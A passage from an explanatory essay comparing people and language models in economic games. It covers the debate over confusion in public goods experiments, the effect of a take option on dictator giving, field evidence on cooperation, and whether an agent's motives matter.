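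Two published letters disputed this. Fosgaard and Wengström objected that the experiment cannot show that the stricter quiz removed the confusion, because it had no comparison group that took an ordinary quiz. They added that participants still cooperated substantially with computers. In *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024) pointed out that 74% of participants in one of the two studies still gave a wrong answer when asked whether the most profitable contribution depends on what others contribute. These participants may have believed that their choice could influence the others within the same round. In *Reply to Strømland et al*, Wang, Li and colleagues answered that experimenters should minimise confusion and not use it to explain cooperation.

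In *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023) told some participants which strategies earn the most for the individual and for the group. If most contributions were mistakes, this should have reduced them, but it had no significant effect. This finding is hard to reconcile with the Lausanne results, unless people learn more from watching their earnings fall than from reading advice.

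Both sides could be partly right, since a player can be confused about the payoffs and also want to be fair. But the dispute affects how to interpret a match between models and people, because a model whose contributions start near 49% and slowly decline may be reproducing human mistakes. Researchers can check this with the same control, by telling the model that its partners are random programs whose earnings go to nobody. If it contributes as much as before, concern for the other players does not explain its contributions.

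### An option to take, and giving outside the laboratory

The dictator game is much harder to misunderstand, because dictators lose every dollar they give. John List in 2007 and Nicholas Bardsley in 2008 raised a different doubt about it. When they let dictators take money from the recipient as well as give it, fewer dictators gave anything.

Suppose a dictator gives $20 because she prefers that outcome to keeping everything. The experimenter then adds an option to take $20 from the other player and leaves her old choices in place. If she cares only about how much each player ends up with, she should either keep giving $20 or start taking, because she has already turned down giving nothing. A dictator who switches to giving nothing is probably responding to how the choice looks, since giving nothing is the meanest option in the standard game but seems decent when she could have taken money.

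People may therefore give some of the 28% to avoid appearing greedy. The ten models in the Perm comparison took less than people did, so they looked kinder in this version too. The models may be less inclined to take, or they may follow a rule against taking that people relax when money is at stake.

Field studies suggest that cooperation in games partly reflects how people behave outside the laboratory. Ernst Fehr and Andreas Leibbrandt studied Brazilian shrimpers, who can cut holes in their fishing buckets to let immature shrimp escape. Those who contributed more in a public goods game cut larger holes. In Ethiopia, Devesh Rustagi and colleagues found that groups of herders with more conditional cooperators planted more trees. But both studies are correlational and concern shared resources in communities where people keep meeting, so they provide little evidence about whether people who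 give to an anonymous stranger in a game are also generous elsewhere.

There is even less evidence of how models behave outside games. i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026) describes agents that gave up their own chance of completing a task to help a group of agents. Sociology researcher Or Rubin of Tel Aviv University offers three hypotheses: the agents yielded to pressure because their training had made them agreeable, they copied the self-sacrifice in human writing, or their training had rewarded them for shared success.

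### Whether the motive matters

A person who gives away $28 has $28 less for food, rent or anything else, while a model's dollars exist only in the prompt. Agents trained by reinforcement learning come a little closer to a real loss, because the points they lose affect what they learn. But when the designer adds a social term to the reward, giving can increase the agent's total, so the agent loses nothing by its own measure. A person who gives because it feels good still gives up something useful, even if the good feeling makes up for it, whereas the agent's points were of no use to it.

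People and models also differ in how they relate to the recipient. People can be moved by another person's need, partly because they have needs themselves. They also give to relatives, friends and neighbours, whom they know and expect to see again, while a language model often starts each conversation with no memory of earlier ones. Anonymous games deliberately remove these relationships, which makes people and models look more alike than they otherwise would.

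Feelings also influence people's choices in games. One example is the dislike of being a "sucker", which Fehr and Gächter think drives punishment. A model can write about such feelings, but its words are weak evidence of its motives, because steering changed the language of Sun and Zhang's model much more than its payments.

There is still a good case that behaviour is what matters. A recipient can spend $50 whatever the giver's reasons, and someone who sends an agent to negotiate needs to know what it will do. Motives are uncertain in people too. When Burton-Chellew and Guérin asked participants what had driven their choices, 54% said making as much money as possible for themselves and another 6% said making more than others. Only 28% said avoiding unequal outcomes, and 12% said helping the group at their own expense. If researchers required evidence of a good motive before using the word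 "cooperation", they could not use it for most of these people either.

An agent's motive affects what it does in situations that nobody has tested. Suppose one agent gives half because the recipient needs the money and another because an even split sounds fair. They behave identically in the standard dictator game. If the recipient is already rich, however, the first agent may give nothing, while the second will still give half. If the recipient is starving, the first may give everything. Researchers can therefore test some claims about motive by changing the recipient's circumstances and observing how much the agent gives. No pattern of gifts can show, however, whether caring about the recipient feels like anything to the agent.
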